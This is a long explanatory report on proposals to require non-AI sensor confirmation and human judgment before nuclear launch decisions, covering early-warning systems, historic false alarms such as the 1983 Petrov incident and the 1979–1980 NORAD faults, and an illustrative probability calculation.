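# Requiring non-AI corroboration of early warnings before nuclear launch decisions

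## How a missile warning is confirmed, and what the proposed rule would add

Under the corroboration rule, if artificial intelligence (AI) flags a nuclear attack, no leader should decide to launch nuclear weapons in reply until independent sensors that do not rely on AI have confirmed the attack and people have judged the evidence for themselves. This strict rule combines several proposals that arms-control writers have made as armed forces add AI to missile-warning systems.

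The United States and Russia, which have the largest arsenals of the nine nuclear-armed states, have long run early warning systems, made up of the satellites, radars, software and crews that detect a missile attack and report it to leaders. Early warning is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and equipment through which leaders receive warnings, make decisions and send orders to nuclear forces. By some estimates, American NC3 consists of more than 200 separate systems, according to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025). They all serve the president, who alone can order a US nuclear strike.

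Minutes matter because of launch on warning, which means launching a retaliatory strike after an attack is detected but before it lands. Missiles in fixed silos are easy to find, and a government that fears losing them may want to fire them before they are destroyed. The United States adopted the option in 1979, after a decade of worry that thousands of Soviet missiles could destroy its silos and command posts in a single attack, according to *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023). US documents use the term "launch under attack", but usage varies. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) reserves that term for a launch after the first detonations and calls the earlier one "launch on tactical warning". It adds that US plans contain elements of both, as well as of riding out the whole attack, and that Washington deliberately does not disclose which it would choose.

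### From the plume to the president

A US warning normally begins in space. Infrared satellites, chiefly those of the Space-Based Infrared System, pick up the hot exhaust plume of a rocket engine, which on an intercontinental missile burns for some three to five minutes. A ground station at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado turns the satellite data into event reports. Most of these have nothing to do with an attack on anyone. Crews at Buckley see between six and 20 missiles in a quiet shift, and a regional war can bring hundreds in a day, according to Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. (Peter Hayes directs the Nautilus Institute, a research group. Peter L. Hays, who wrote *On the Precipice*, teaches at George Washington University.)

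Detecting a possible launch is therefore easier than assessing it. The crew has to work out whether the signal comes from a missile, since solar glare and the aurora can produce something similar, and whether the missile threatens the United States or its allies. In a fictional scene set in 2028, which Falcone and colleagues based on open sources, an operator has less than two minutes to evaluate and report a warning.

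Ground radar detects a missile later, once it has climbed above the radar's horizon, which takes several minutes more for a launch deep inside Russia. By then the engine has usually burned out and the plume has gone. The radar measures the path of the missile and its warheads, and computers use this to calculate where they will land. The main US warning radars are in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and Britain.

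The reports go to the North American Aerospace Defense Command, a joint US-Canadian headquarters whose commander assesses whether North America is under attack. According to Falcone and colleagues, an assessment of "medium or high confidence" is enough to alert the White House and bring the president and advisers together in an emergency conference. Hays describes an escalating series of such conferences. Participants weigh the warning data in the early ones, confirm the details and coordinate a response in a missile attack conference, and oversee the sending of orders in a final one. If the president decides to strike, he proves his identity with codes on a card and picks from prepared options. Nobody can disable a land-based missile once it has left the silo.

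Hays puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and "only minutes" for a missile from a submarine. Falcone and colleagues subtract five minutes for the launch sequence from a 30-minute flight, which leaves 25 minutes for everything else. The table extends this calculation, using two minutes for satellite detection and a 12-minute flight for a submarine-launched missile. Both figures are assumptions for illustration, and a missile launched from a submarine close to the coast could arrive sooner.

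| Step | Land-based missile, 30-minute flight | Submarine-launched missile, 12-minute flight |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the plume | up to 2 minutes | up to 2 minutes |
| Crew evaluates and reports | up to 2 minutes | up to 2 minutes |
| Conference, briefing and decision | about 21 minutes | about 3 minutes |
| Launch sequence | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Radar confirmation | during the conference | perhaps during it, perhaps too late |

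Published estimates of how long the president has to decide differ because they are measured from different moments. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, gives potentially less than 20 minutes from detection. A Vox estimate, cited in 112.ua's *AI is Changing the US Nuclear Strategy*, is two or three minutes from when the president receives the report that follows confirmation.

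### Two kinds of sensor

Waiting for the radar provides a check that more satellites could not. Dual phenomenology means confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor that rely on different physical effects. Infrared satellites detect heat and radars detect reflected radio waves, so sunlight on a cloud may fool the satellite but should not produce a radar track. A common-cause failure, in which one fault makes two supposedly independent channels wrong at the same time, can still defeat this check.

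The fullest public description of the practice is Strategic Instruction 534-16. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters responsible for US nuclear forces, issued it in September 2011 and may have replaced it since. The Nautilus Institute obtained a partly redacted copy of the 111-page text in 2018 under the Freedom of Information Act, and Hayes published his analysis in July 2026.

The STRATCOM instruction treats dual phenomenology largely as a measure of coverage. STRATCOM grades each type of sensor green if it covers at least 75 percent of a threat area, yellow if it covers from 25 to just under 75 percent, and red below 25 percent. "Warning coverage" measures how well the system can detect intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles by infrared and radar together. The instruction divides warning into detection, discrimination (sorting threatening events from the rest) and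 notification. In it, STRATCOM acknowledges that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated", but still demands "unambiguous" information for nuclear warning. Hayes finds that word so often in the text that he calls the expectation possibly "delusional". By contrast, STRATCOM accepts more false reports in return for speed when warning of short-range missiles aimed at forces abroad.

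Two safeguards in that regional network are much weaker than the corroboration their names suggest. "Stereo" coverage means that two infrared satellites view the same plume from different angles, which helps locate the missile, but both satellites depend on heat. "Two action release" requires an operator to take two separate steps before a report goes out. It does not involve a second person, and a site commander can suspend it in a crisis.

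On the published evidence, dual phenomenology guides the assessment of a warning but does not bind the president. STRATCOM wrote its instruction for the people who produce warnings. The instruction describes their product as information to support decisions by the president and others, and it places no condition on those decisions. Jamestown's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* goes further, describing dual phenomenology as a requirement that two sources confirm an incoming missile before the United States retaliates. Hays also uses the word "requirement", but he applies it to the warning, and he thinks satellite indications alone might suffice to wake the president. Falcone and colleagues write that the president may decide before anyone has conclusively established that the warning is genuine. Classified orders could be stricter, but going by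 what is public, a binding rule would be new even if early warning did not involve AI.

### Where AI comes in

Computers have filtered missile warnings almost from the start. The radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, designed in the mid-1950s, processed their signals automatically because, as Hays notes, unaided operators could not pick missiles out of the clutter. By the 1970s, US warning satellites were also recognising missile plumes automatically.

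Sources differ on whether that counts as AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which reports on a workshop with 30 specialists, describes rule-based "classic AI" as already in use to fuse data from several command centres for tactical warning. The same organisation's memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* describes simpler forms of AI in the early-warning sensors too. Yet Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3. Jack Shanahan is a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, so he is unlikely to have overlooked the older software. He presumably meant machine learning, in which a program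 finds patterns in data instead of following rules that people wrote.

Machine learning is now moving closer. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, collects several US examples:

- **Detection.** Software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles.
- **Tracking.** In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing a program for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to discard false missile tracks.
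- **Fusion.** The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would draw connections between satellite, radar and other intelligence data. Fusion software is the general term for programs that combine reports from several sensors into one assessment.

Using AI to advise leaders would be a further step. Hays imagines tools that model how a crisis might escalate and how an adversary would react. But according to a 2026 article in War on the Rocks, the Pentagon's AI efforts now focus mainly on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

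There are decent reasons to use AI in early warning. A program that filters out false tracks would prevent some false alarms, and Hays argues that clearer data could give leaders more time to confer. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop listed classic AI for early warning among the low-stakes uses, but saw more risk when they discussed generative AI (the kind behind chatbots).

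The case against using AI for early warning starts with the training data. No one has recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to train their models partly on simulations, which rest on intelligence estimates of other countries' weapons. Falcone and colleagues warn that a model trained on too much data on Russian and Chinese missiles could misclassify a new North Korean one.

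They also explain that because attacks almost never happen, a program that reports "no attack" every day is right nearly every time, and its operators come to trust it more than its record on real attacks could justify. This trust contributes to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Chaudhry and Klein (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, call it unlikely that people would contradict an AI system that reported a launch.

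Fusion software deserves particular suspicion because it can undermine dual phenomenology even when the satellite and radar are fully independent of each other. If one program merges their reports and senior officials see only the merged result, an error in that program will look to them exactly like agreement between two sensors.

### What "non-AI" could mean

The corroboration rule asks for sensors that do not depend on AI, and the phrase has at least three readings with quite different consequences.

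The plainest reading of the rule is that the confirming sensor must contain no AI. If AI includes rule-based signal processing, as it does in the workshop report, this is nearly impossible to meet, because the radars are useless without automatic processing. The requirement is workable if AI means only machine learning, though engineers would have to keep learned models out of at least one chain, from the antenna to the crew's display, through every future upgrade. An auditor could check that fairly easily. But a radar free of machine learning offers little protection if its output passes through the same learned fusion program as the satellite's.

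Another reading of the rule allows AI in both channels but forbids them to share it. The satellite and radar channels would use separate models, training data and software until a person compares the results. This addresses common-cause failure, which a second sensor is meant to guard against. The separation would be difficult to prove, however. Two teams could train different models on simulations that rest on the same mistaken estimate of a foreign missile, and both models would then fail together.

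The remaining interpretation of the rule is that crews must be able to look at unprocessed data. In the fictional scene by Falcone and colleagues, a sergeant at Buckley used to check each alarm against his sensor's settings and raw output. Modernisation made the raw data inaccessible to him, so he can no longer question the system's verdict. Restoring his access would let him judge the evidence himself, but he would still have no more than two minutes, and even in the 1950s operators could not interpret completely raw radar returns unaided. Crews could realistically use lightly processed data, with regular practice in reading it.

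Requiring separate AI systems would do the most to keep the warning channels independent, while requiring access to the underlying data would do the most to reduce automation bias. Keeping machine learning out of one channel altogether is cruder, but it is probably the only requirement that one government could explain to another in a sentence. A rule could combine all three, but one that says only "non-AI" would leave the choice to whoever writes the software contract.

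### Who asks for what

No leading advocate has proposed the strict rule in full. Each of its elements has supporters, but those supporters want rather different things.

Higgins comes closest to the proposed rule on independent confirmation. Writing for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, he asks that decision-makers never rely solely on AI and always be able to check its conclusions against other independent sources. He suggests using several algorithms trained on different data, and wants warning systems to keep working if the AI fails. But he doesn't require a check before launch, and he doesn't bar the independent sources from using AI. He is also fairly hopeful about the technology, which he thinks could reduce close calls.

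Falcone and colleagues would change the decision itself. They take up "decide under attack," a proposal by the retired admiral James Winnefeld under which the president could order a delayed strike and cancel it if the warning proved false. The delay would allow time for more sensor data or for confirmation that warheads had landed. This is a demanding form of corroboration, and it would cover any false warning, whether caused by an algorithm, a hacker or a broken sensor. However, they offer it as a posture for the president to adopt and do not require the confirming evidence to be free of AI.

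The preference for non-AI methods is clearest in Chaudhry and Klein, who wrote for the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk. They want the United States to prohibit or very tightly constrain AI in the highest-risk military decisions, minimise advanced AI wherever safer alternatives exist, and require meaningful human control at each step. They doubt that anyone could independently verify an AI system's conclusions in the minutes a missile takes to arrive. If they are right, this is also a problem for the corroboration rule, which depends on such verification. The Federation of American Scientists' workshop report recommends first comparing any proposed AI with simpler alternatives, and making the most sensitive components, such as launch authority, off limits to AI.

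Nearly everyone endorses a role for human judgment. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, puts meaningful human control first among five principles. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, regards requiring a person to take or approve a decision (a "human in the loop") as necessary but clearly insufficient. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, gave these remarks at a meeting of Nobel laureates in Italy in July 2026. He wants algorithms that assist early warning to stay physically disconnected from launch authority, and he opposes AI-assisted software for choosing nuclear targets. Disconnection would prevent a program from starting a launch by itself, but it would not help if a false warning had convinced a president, which is the case the corroboration rule addresses.

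The same meeting adopted the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). Its signatories call for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems, fail-safe reviews, longer decision times and a move away from launch on warning, but they do not mention a second sensor. Isabelle Williams's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026) describes a fail-safe review as a comprehensive, independent and periodic check of nuclear systems against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Williams argues that human control means little if decision-makers depend on AI-generated assessments or have no time to do otherwise. Reviewers could find that two warning channels share a model, but the review would not determine how a president should respond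 to an alarm.

Shanahan makes a more modest proposal than the strict rule. He wants explicit disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to assessments that support nuclear options, and he wants leaders to understand what part AI played in the intelligence before them. He worries that AI in neighbouring systems, such as intelligence analysis and conventional sensors, will shape a nuclear decision without the decision-makers' knowledge. The strict rule could hardly work without such disclosure, because the people in the conference cannot apply a rule about AI-flagged warnings if none of them knows that AI flagged the warning.

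More detailed proposals may follow, as the Arms Control Association and two partners are preparing a set of specific options titled *Firebreaks*. The association's editorial *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* urges regular official reporting on AI tools in nuclear operations, with independent audits. Its feature *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards.

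Any version of the rule that did bind the president would restrict the response to some attacks far more than to others. In an attack by land-based missiles, the president would have to wait for the radars but should still have some minutes left afterwards. If a submarine fired from near the coast, there would be perhaps three minutes for the whole conference. Confirmation could easily come too late, and the rule would then amount to giving up launch on warning. Kimball and the laureates would welcome that, but a government that wants to keep the option would see it as the main objection to the rule.

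## Past false alarms and how they were caught

Early-warning systems have produced enough false alarms to give some idea of what a second check can do. In the best-known case, the Soviet alarm of September 1983, an officer rejected a satellite warning before any radar could have contradicted it. Different kinds of checks caught four other false alarms between 1960 and 1995.

### Serpukhov-15, 26 September 1983

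Shortly after midnight, Moscow time, Soviet early-warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at Serpukhov-15, the secret bunker where the Soviet Union monitored the satellites. Four more reports followed, according to *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022), a news article that draws on a 1999 Washington Post account.

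The satellites had picked up sunlight. Geoffrey Forden of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology explains in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that their designers had tried to prevent this. US warning satellites look down on the whole face of the Earth, but the Soviet ones looked at its edge, where a rising missile would stand out against black space and the atmosphere would dim reflections from clouds and snow. That night the sun, a satellite and the US missile fields lined up in a way that maximised the glare from high clouds. The system had become operational only the year before, and Forden thinks this may have been the first time the alignment had occurred.

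A computer program classified the glare as missile launches. The program was conventional automation, not AI, but people now fear that AI could make a similar error and misclassify a signal that its designers may not have foreseen.

Petrov had been told repeatedly that an American attack would be massive. He later explained that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, he also checked for visual confirmation of a launch, then reported the alarm as false to the command centre above him.

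Forden tells the story differently and has Petrov refusing to pass the alert to his superiors. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, doubts that Petrov could have held it back. In an earlier post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), he writes that the computer sent such alarms up the chain automatically. Petrov's contribution was to telephone and insist that the computer was wrong. (Podvig's 2025 paper is less definite, and allows that lower command centres may have had to confirm some alarms first.)

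Radar can hardly have helped Petrov. The broadcaster History reports that the lack of radar confirmation added to his suspicion, but that early, the radars would have shown nothing even in a real attack. Podvig points out that the Soviet Union, unlike the United States, had no radars deployed forward of its own territory. Rough geometry suggests that a missile from Montana or North Dakota would have flown for more than ten minutes before it rose above the horizon of a radar on the Soviet Arctic coast. Forden thinks the whole alarm probably lasted less than ten minutes. If so, Petrov decided before a second type of sensor could have detected an attack, and the case is much more direct evidence for human judgment than for dual phenomenology.

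Petrov's judgment also depended heavily on luck. He reasoned that five missiles were too few for a real attack, and this worked because the error happened to look implausible. Forden suggests that if the glare had produced hundreds of false launches, the Soviet Union might have fired its own missiles by mistake. And if the United States had opened a war with a handful of missiles, the same reasoning would have led Petrov to dismiss a genuine attack. His visual check is a better model for a rule because it gave him evidence other than the program's output.

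### How close the alarm came to a launch

Podvig argues that the Soviet Union would not have launched its missiles whatever Petrov had said, though popular accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Podvig praises Petrov's decision and sees no reason to doubt his account of the night.

In Podvig's reconstruction, the alarm still had to pass through the command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. If it passed these checks, the duty officer at the General Staff would have set up a conference call that probably included the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. They could then have issued a "preliminary command", which would have enabled the Soviet equipment to carry out a launch order, something it physically could not do in peacetime. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation of the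 attack, which planners expected to come from nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

Soviet planners could wait for explosions because they expected part of their force to survive. Under the assumptions in one document that Podvig cites, only about 15 percent of mobile missile launchers would be left after an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Waiting for explosions gives a government the most reliable corroboration of an attack, but it means accepting that the first warheads will land.

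Podvig bases this account on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, because almost no documents on Soviet accidents exist. He concedes that the system technically allowed a launch on warning alone, and that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm. Soviet relations with Washington were also extremely tense in autumn 1983. Still, his version is more convincing than the popular one, because he explains how an alarm would have become an order. The more likely danger was a preliminary command, which would have removed one safeguard during a crisis without launching anything.

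According to Forden, the Soviet Union apparently responded by putting new warning satellites into geostationary orbit so that at least one satellite would always have a view free of glare. The new satellites added a second angle on the same physical effect, much like the "stereo" coverage in today's US regional network.

### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, the new US missile-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, picked up echoes from the rising moon and set off the highest alarm level at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD). The radar had been working for only a few days, and the United States had no operational warning satellites. *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force history by Ray, records that NORAD staff treated the alarm as false because the computers had not predicted any points of impact. According to *The Evolution of US Strategic Command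 and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, did the same.

The successful check therefore tested whether a single sensor's data were internally consistent. Neither history records how long the decision took. Ray writes that the moon took 20 minutes to climb from the radar's lower beam to its upper one, far longer than a missile would have taken, but doesn't say whether anyone noticed this at the time.

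Later accounts add two dramatic details that are not in Ray's history. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright 2015) says the system reported an attack with 99.9 percent certainty, and *Time* described a television reconstruction in which officers considered advising Washington to retaliate.

The Air Force had required the radars to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects but had evidently not considered the moon. Engineers soon stopped the moon's echoes from reaching the computer. New false alarms then came from vehicles driving near the antennas, and later from satellites and their debris.

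### False attacks on American screens

The US false alarms of 1979 and 1980 are the best argument for giving the people who judge a warning an independent route to the sensor data. In both years the satellites and radars were working normally, and the false attack data entered the system at a later stage.

On 9 November 1979, a test scenario of a mass Soviet attack somehow reached the live displays at NORAD. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described what followed in a memo to President Jimmy Carter, now declassified with its covering notes as *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). The displays showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but radars had detected no missiles and satellites no launches. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon spotted anomalies in less than a minute because they also received critical sensor data that bypassed NORAD's computer. An emergency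 conference judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counted from when the test data appeared.

Brown concluded that the design "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". He was reassuring a president, and other accounts describe a larger military response. Brown wrote that no US nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but Kimball (2019) reports that bomber and missile forces were on full alert. According to Forden, missile crews received a preliminary warning, at least ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president.

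The investigators never fully explained the failure. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, reported that they could not reproduce it and left open whether a person or a computer had caused it (Hartinger, 1980). NORAD officials had previously asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request failed for lack of funds, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

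The next fault was smaller and took longer to clear up. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending messages in the format of an attack report, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. A faulty chip began changing some of the zeros to twos at random, as two US senators explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980). At about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles. The count soon jumped to 200. Within two minutes SAC ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, according to *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), another memo from Brown to Carter.

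Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and different command posts were receiving different totals. At one point the Pentagon's display showed 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly all landed already. Yet the formal conference did not end until 32 minutes after the first false display, longer than an intercontinental missile's flight.

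One reason for the delay was that NORAD's own screens showed no attack. The crew there could not see what their computer was sending to everyone else and had to assume it matched what they saw. Brown told Carter in August that this had kept the people best qualified to analyse the discrepancy from observing it (Department of Defense, *False Alerts*, 1980). The fault recurred on 6 June, despite a software change meant to catch it, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

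SAC then changed its procedure. Previously, its duty officer had to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack. Now, in most conditions, he had to compare NORAD's report with data directly from the sensors. This is a close precedent for the corroboration rule, although it applied to preparing aircraft for take-off, which is reversible, and not to launching missiles.

The 1979 and 1980 faults occurred between the sensors and the people, roughly where modern fusion software would operate. Officers at the time could still check the processed data against another source.

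### A real rocket

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It climbed to nearly 930 miles. According to Forden, it looked to the crews like a US Trident missile on its way to explode high in the atmosphere and blind Russia's radars. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had for the first time activated his "nuclear football", the device that connects the president with his military advisers.

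The mistake was about the rocket's type and purpose, so a second sensor would not have corrected it. An infrared satellite with a view of the launch site would have detected a real plume and confirmed the first sensor's detection.

Forden argues that satellites also helped. Russia still had continuous coverage of the US missile fields, so Yeltsin's display must have shown that no mass launch was under way. That would have been independent evidence about the supposed attack, though not about the rocket itself. However, Forden infers this from the satellites' coverage, not from Russian records, and his estimate that the alarm lasted less than ten minutes is also approximate. The notification that the organisers issued before the launch could have helped more. A rule that counted only agreement between sensors could have treated the Norwegian rocket as a confirmed attack.

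### What the cases can prove

The famous alarms were a tiny share of the warnings that crews had to assess. Hart and Goldwater report that US command posts held 78 conferences in 1979 to evaluate possible threats to North America, and another 69 in the first half of 1980. Only four alarms in those 18 months led to a threat assessment conference, the next level. Two came from the computer faults described above. In another, one of three West Coast radars reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had fired a missile towards the sea off Oregon (Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*). The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit. The fourth involved real Soviet missiles fired in a training exercise.

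These figures suggest that ordinary checks catch nearly all false warnings early. They do not include a failure rate for any particular check, and no comparable count is publicly available for the Soviet Union.

Even the American records have gaps. NORAD kept no log of false data from its own equipment before June 1980, although its spokesmen guessed that such errors occurred two or three times a year. The public did not learn of a precursor to the June alarms, on 28 May 1980, until the National Security Archive published the documents in 2012.

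Historians disagree on the date of the famous 3 a.m. phone call in which an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to report 2,200 Soviet missiles. The National Security Archive places the call in November 1979, and Kimball places it in June 1980. The hour fits June much better, and so does the missile count, because the June fault put twos in place of zeros. But the memoir that tells the story blames exercise tapes, which fit November.

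Selection bias is a more serious problem. Historians can study only the alarms that somebody caught, so the record was bound to make the safeguards look good. All five alarms also occurred in peacetime. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the political scientist Scott Sagan thinks the US alarms could have turned out worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis.

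The record is equally one-sided about the drawbacks of checking, because it includes no real nuclear attack. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" in the command posts after officers had rejected the false data, and asked whether crews could have handled a real attack that began during that confusion. Brown wanted to be sure that repeated false alarms would not lead anyone to ignore a real one.

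## How much a second check is worth: a calculation and the experiments

No early warning system has ever had to detect a nuclear attack, so nobody can measure how well a second check would work during one. A small calculation can still show what the check's value depends on. All the numbers in it are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

### A worked example

Suppose satellites give one false attack warning a year and radar wrongly confirms one in 1,000 of these. If the two systems' errors are independent, radar will confirm a false satellite warning about once every 1,000 years.

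Now suppose that the sensors are no worse than before, but 5 percent of the false warnings come from a fault in both channels, such as an error in common AI software. Radar then confirms all of that 5 percent, plus one in 1,000 of the rest. The yearly rate of doubly confirmed false alarms is 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001), or about 0.051, which is about one every 20 years.

How much leaders should trust a confirmed warning also depends on how often real attacks happen. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, and that satellites would detect it with probability 0.99 and radar with probability 0.95. Both would detect it with probability 0.99 × 0.95, or 0.94, so genuine confirmed warnings would occur 0.00094 times a year. With independent channels, false confirmed warnings would occur 0.001 times a year, so a confirmed warning would be real about 48 percent of the time, compared with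 about 2 percent with the shared fault.

Satellites alone miss 1 percent of real attacks, but requiring both sensors to agree raises this to about 6 percent.

| Arrangement | False alarm passes the check | Chance that a warning is real | Real attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites alone | once a year | 0.1% | 1% |
| Both sensors, no shared faults | once in 1,000 years | 48% | 6% |
| Both sensors, 0.1% of false warnings from a shared fault | once in 500 years | 32% | 6% |
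| Both sensors, 1% from a shared fault | once in 90 years | 8% | 6% |
| Both sensors, 5% from a shared fault | once in 20 years | 2% | 6% |

Even with perfectly independent sensors, a doubly confirmed warning has about an even chance of being real, because attacks are so rare in the example. If a crisis raised the yearly chance of an attack to 1 in 100, a confirmed warning would be real about 90 percent of the time with independent sensors, but only 16 percent of the time with the 5 percent shared fault.

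Better radar would hardly help against a shared fault. If radar wrongly confirmed only one false warning in 10,000, the bottom row of the table would still read "once in 20 years". To improve that figure, an engineer would have to separate the channels. The example also understates the risk of shared software, because it ignores faults that hide a real attack from both sensors at once.

### How likely is a shared fault?

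The 5 percent is a guess, but it doesn't look absurdly high given the American record. Computer faults downstream of the sensors caused two of the four most serious US alarms of 1979 and early 1980. If officers had had no other route to the sensor data, such a fault could have produced false warnings that appeared to come from both a satellite and a radar.

The Pentagon is now looking for software to use at about this point. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Defense Innovation Unit wants a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine" to fuse radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports. It should produce alerts with confidence scores within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. The alerts could go to an analyst or straight into automated workflows. Peck describes a tool for missile defence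 and space threats, and does not connect it with nuclear launch decisions. If it were used for those decisions, it would carry the usual risk of fusion software.

An attacker could also cause a shared fault. Falcone and colleagues concede that an adversary who faked a convincing signal across several systems and then disrupted communications might defeat even their delayed-strike proposal. They compare safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, which stop an accident as long as the holes do not line up. An attacker would try to line them up, so past fault rates may be a poor guide to the danger.

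### Minutes leaders may not have

Confirmation takes time, and Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, gives missile flight times of eight to 35 minutes. Faster software can shorten the analysis, but radar still cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) mathematically models the same tension for intelligence analysts, who must time a warning to balance the risk of a false alert against the risk of a missed one, given how long the response takes.

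Hypersonic glide weapons, which manoeuvre on the way to their target, make the problem worse. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) estimates that they cut decision time to less than ten minutes. Hruby and Miller's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) explains that ground radars detect them late in their flight. A rule that required ground radar confirmation could therefore fail against the weapons that leave the least time to decide.

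Hruby and Miller also offer two partial answers. The second sensor could be another type of satellite, if it relies on a different physical effect from the infrared one. Leaders could also start conferring as soon as the first report arrived, then adjust their options if the confirming data did not support it. The corroboration rule would then delay only the launch order, though an attack from a submarine near the coast would still leave too little time.

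More generally, a state can wait if its forces will survive the attack. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of US silo-based missiles would probably survive a first strike. They also cite an analysis that found the United States would have more warheads per target after a Russian strike than before it. The ratio would rise because Russia would have emptied many of its silos, leaving fewer military targets to hit. Submarines at sea add to the surviving force.

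For such a state, the 6 percent of attacks missed in the example are much less alarming than they look, because a "miss" means only that no confirmed warning arrives before the warheads do. The president or a successor could still retaliate afterwards.

The reply is weaker for a government with a small or exposed arsenal. Hruby and Miller warn that if AI made mobile missiles easier to find, countries with few weapons might adopt launch on warning for fear of losing them. Those governments would have the most reason to reject a rule that made them wait, and they might also have the least reliable sensors.

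### Missed attacks

In the example, radar fails about once in 20,000 years to confirm an attack that the satellites have detected. In that time, the requirement for radar confirmation stops nearly 20,000 false warnings, or about 19,000 with the 5 percent shared fault. Most of those warnings would never have led to a launch anyway, since crews and conferences catch them too. Even so, the requirement would do more harm than good only if a government considered one delayed retaliation worse than thousands of unchecked alarms.

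The calculation treats radar failures as random, but an enemy would try to cause them. Falcone and colleagues describe an attacker who combines a real strike with cyber operations meant to make the president more uncertain. If the attacker knew that the United States would never launch without radar confirmation, the radars would be an obvious target, and the true chance of a miss could be far above 6 percent. Keeping the rule secret would reduce this danger, but a secret rule could not serve as a promise to other countries.

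Falcone and colleagues reply that a delayed response removes much of the attacker's incentive, because blinding the radars gains little if retaliation will come anyway. So this objection, like the one about time, holds mainly where the arsenal could not survive an attack.

### AI that prevents false alarms

A ban on AI in early warning could backfire, because AI may prevent more false alarms than it causes. Reim reports in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that US crews face about 1,200 false alarms for each real missile launch, and that Northrop Grumman's machine-learning software removes 80% of the false tracks from SBIRS's high-orbit infrared satellites.

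When a track looks wrong, the software marks it and leaves the decision to the operator, according to the defence news outlet C4ISRNET. A Northrop director told the outlet that the need is growing because more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks. The $5.4 million project won $3 million in an in-house competition at Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the US Space Force. The command planned to accept the software for operations by early 2025.

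This is a favourable case for machine learning. Northrop trained the software on real-world data, which are plentiful because countries often test and fire missiles. Recognising a large nuclear attack is a different task, and that is where critics worry about a shortage of data.

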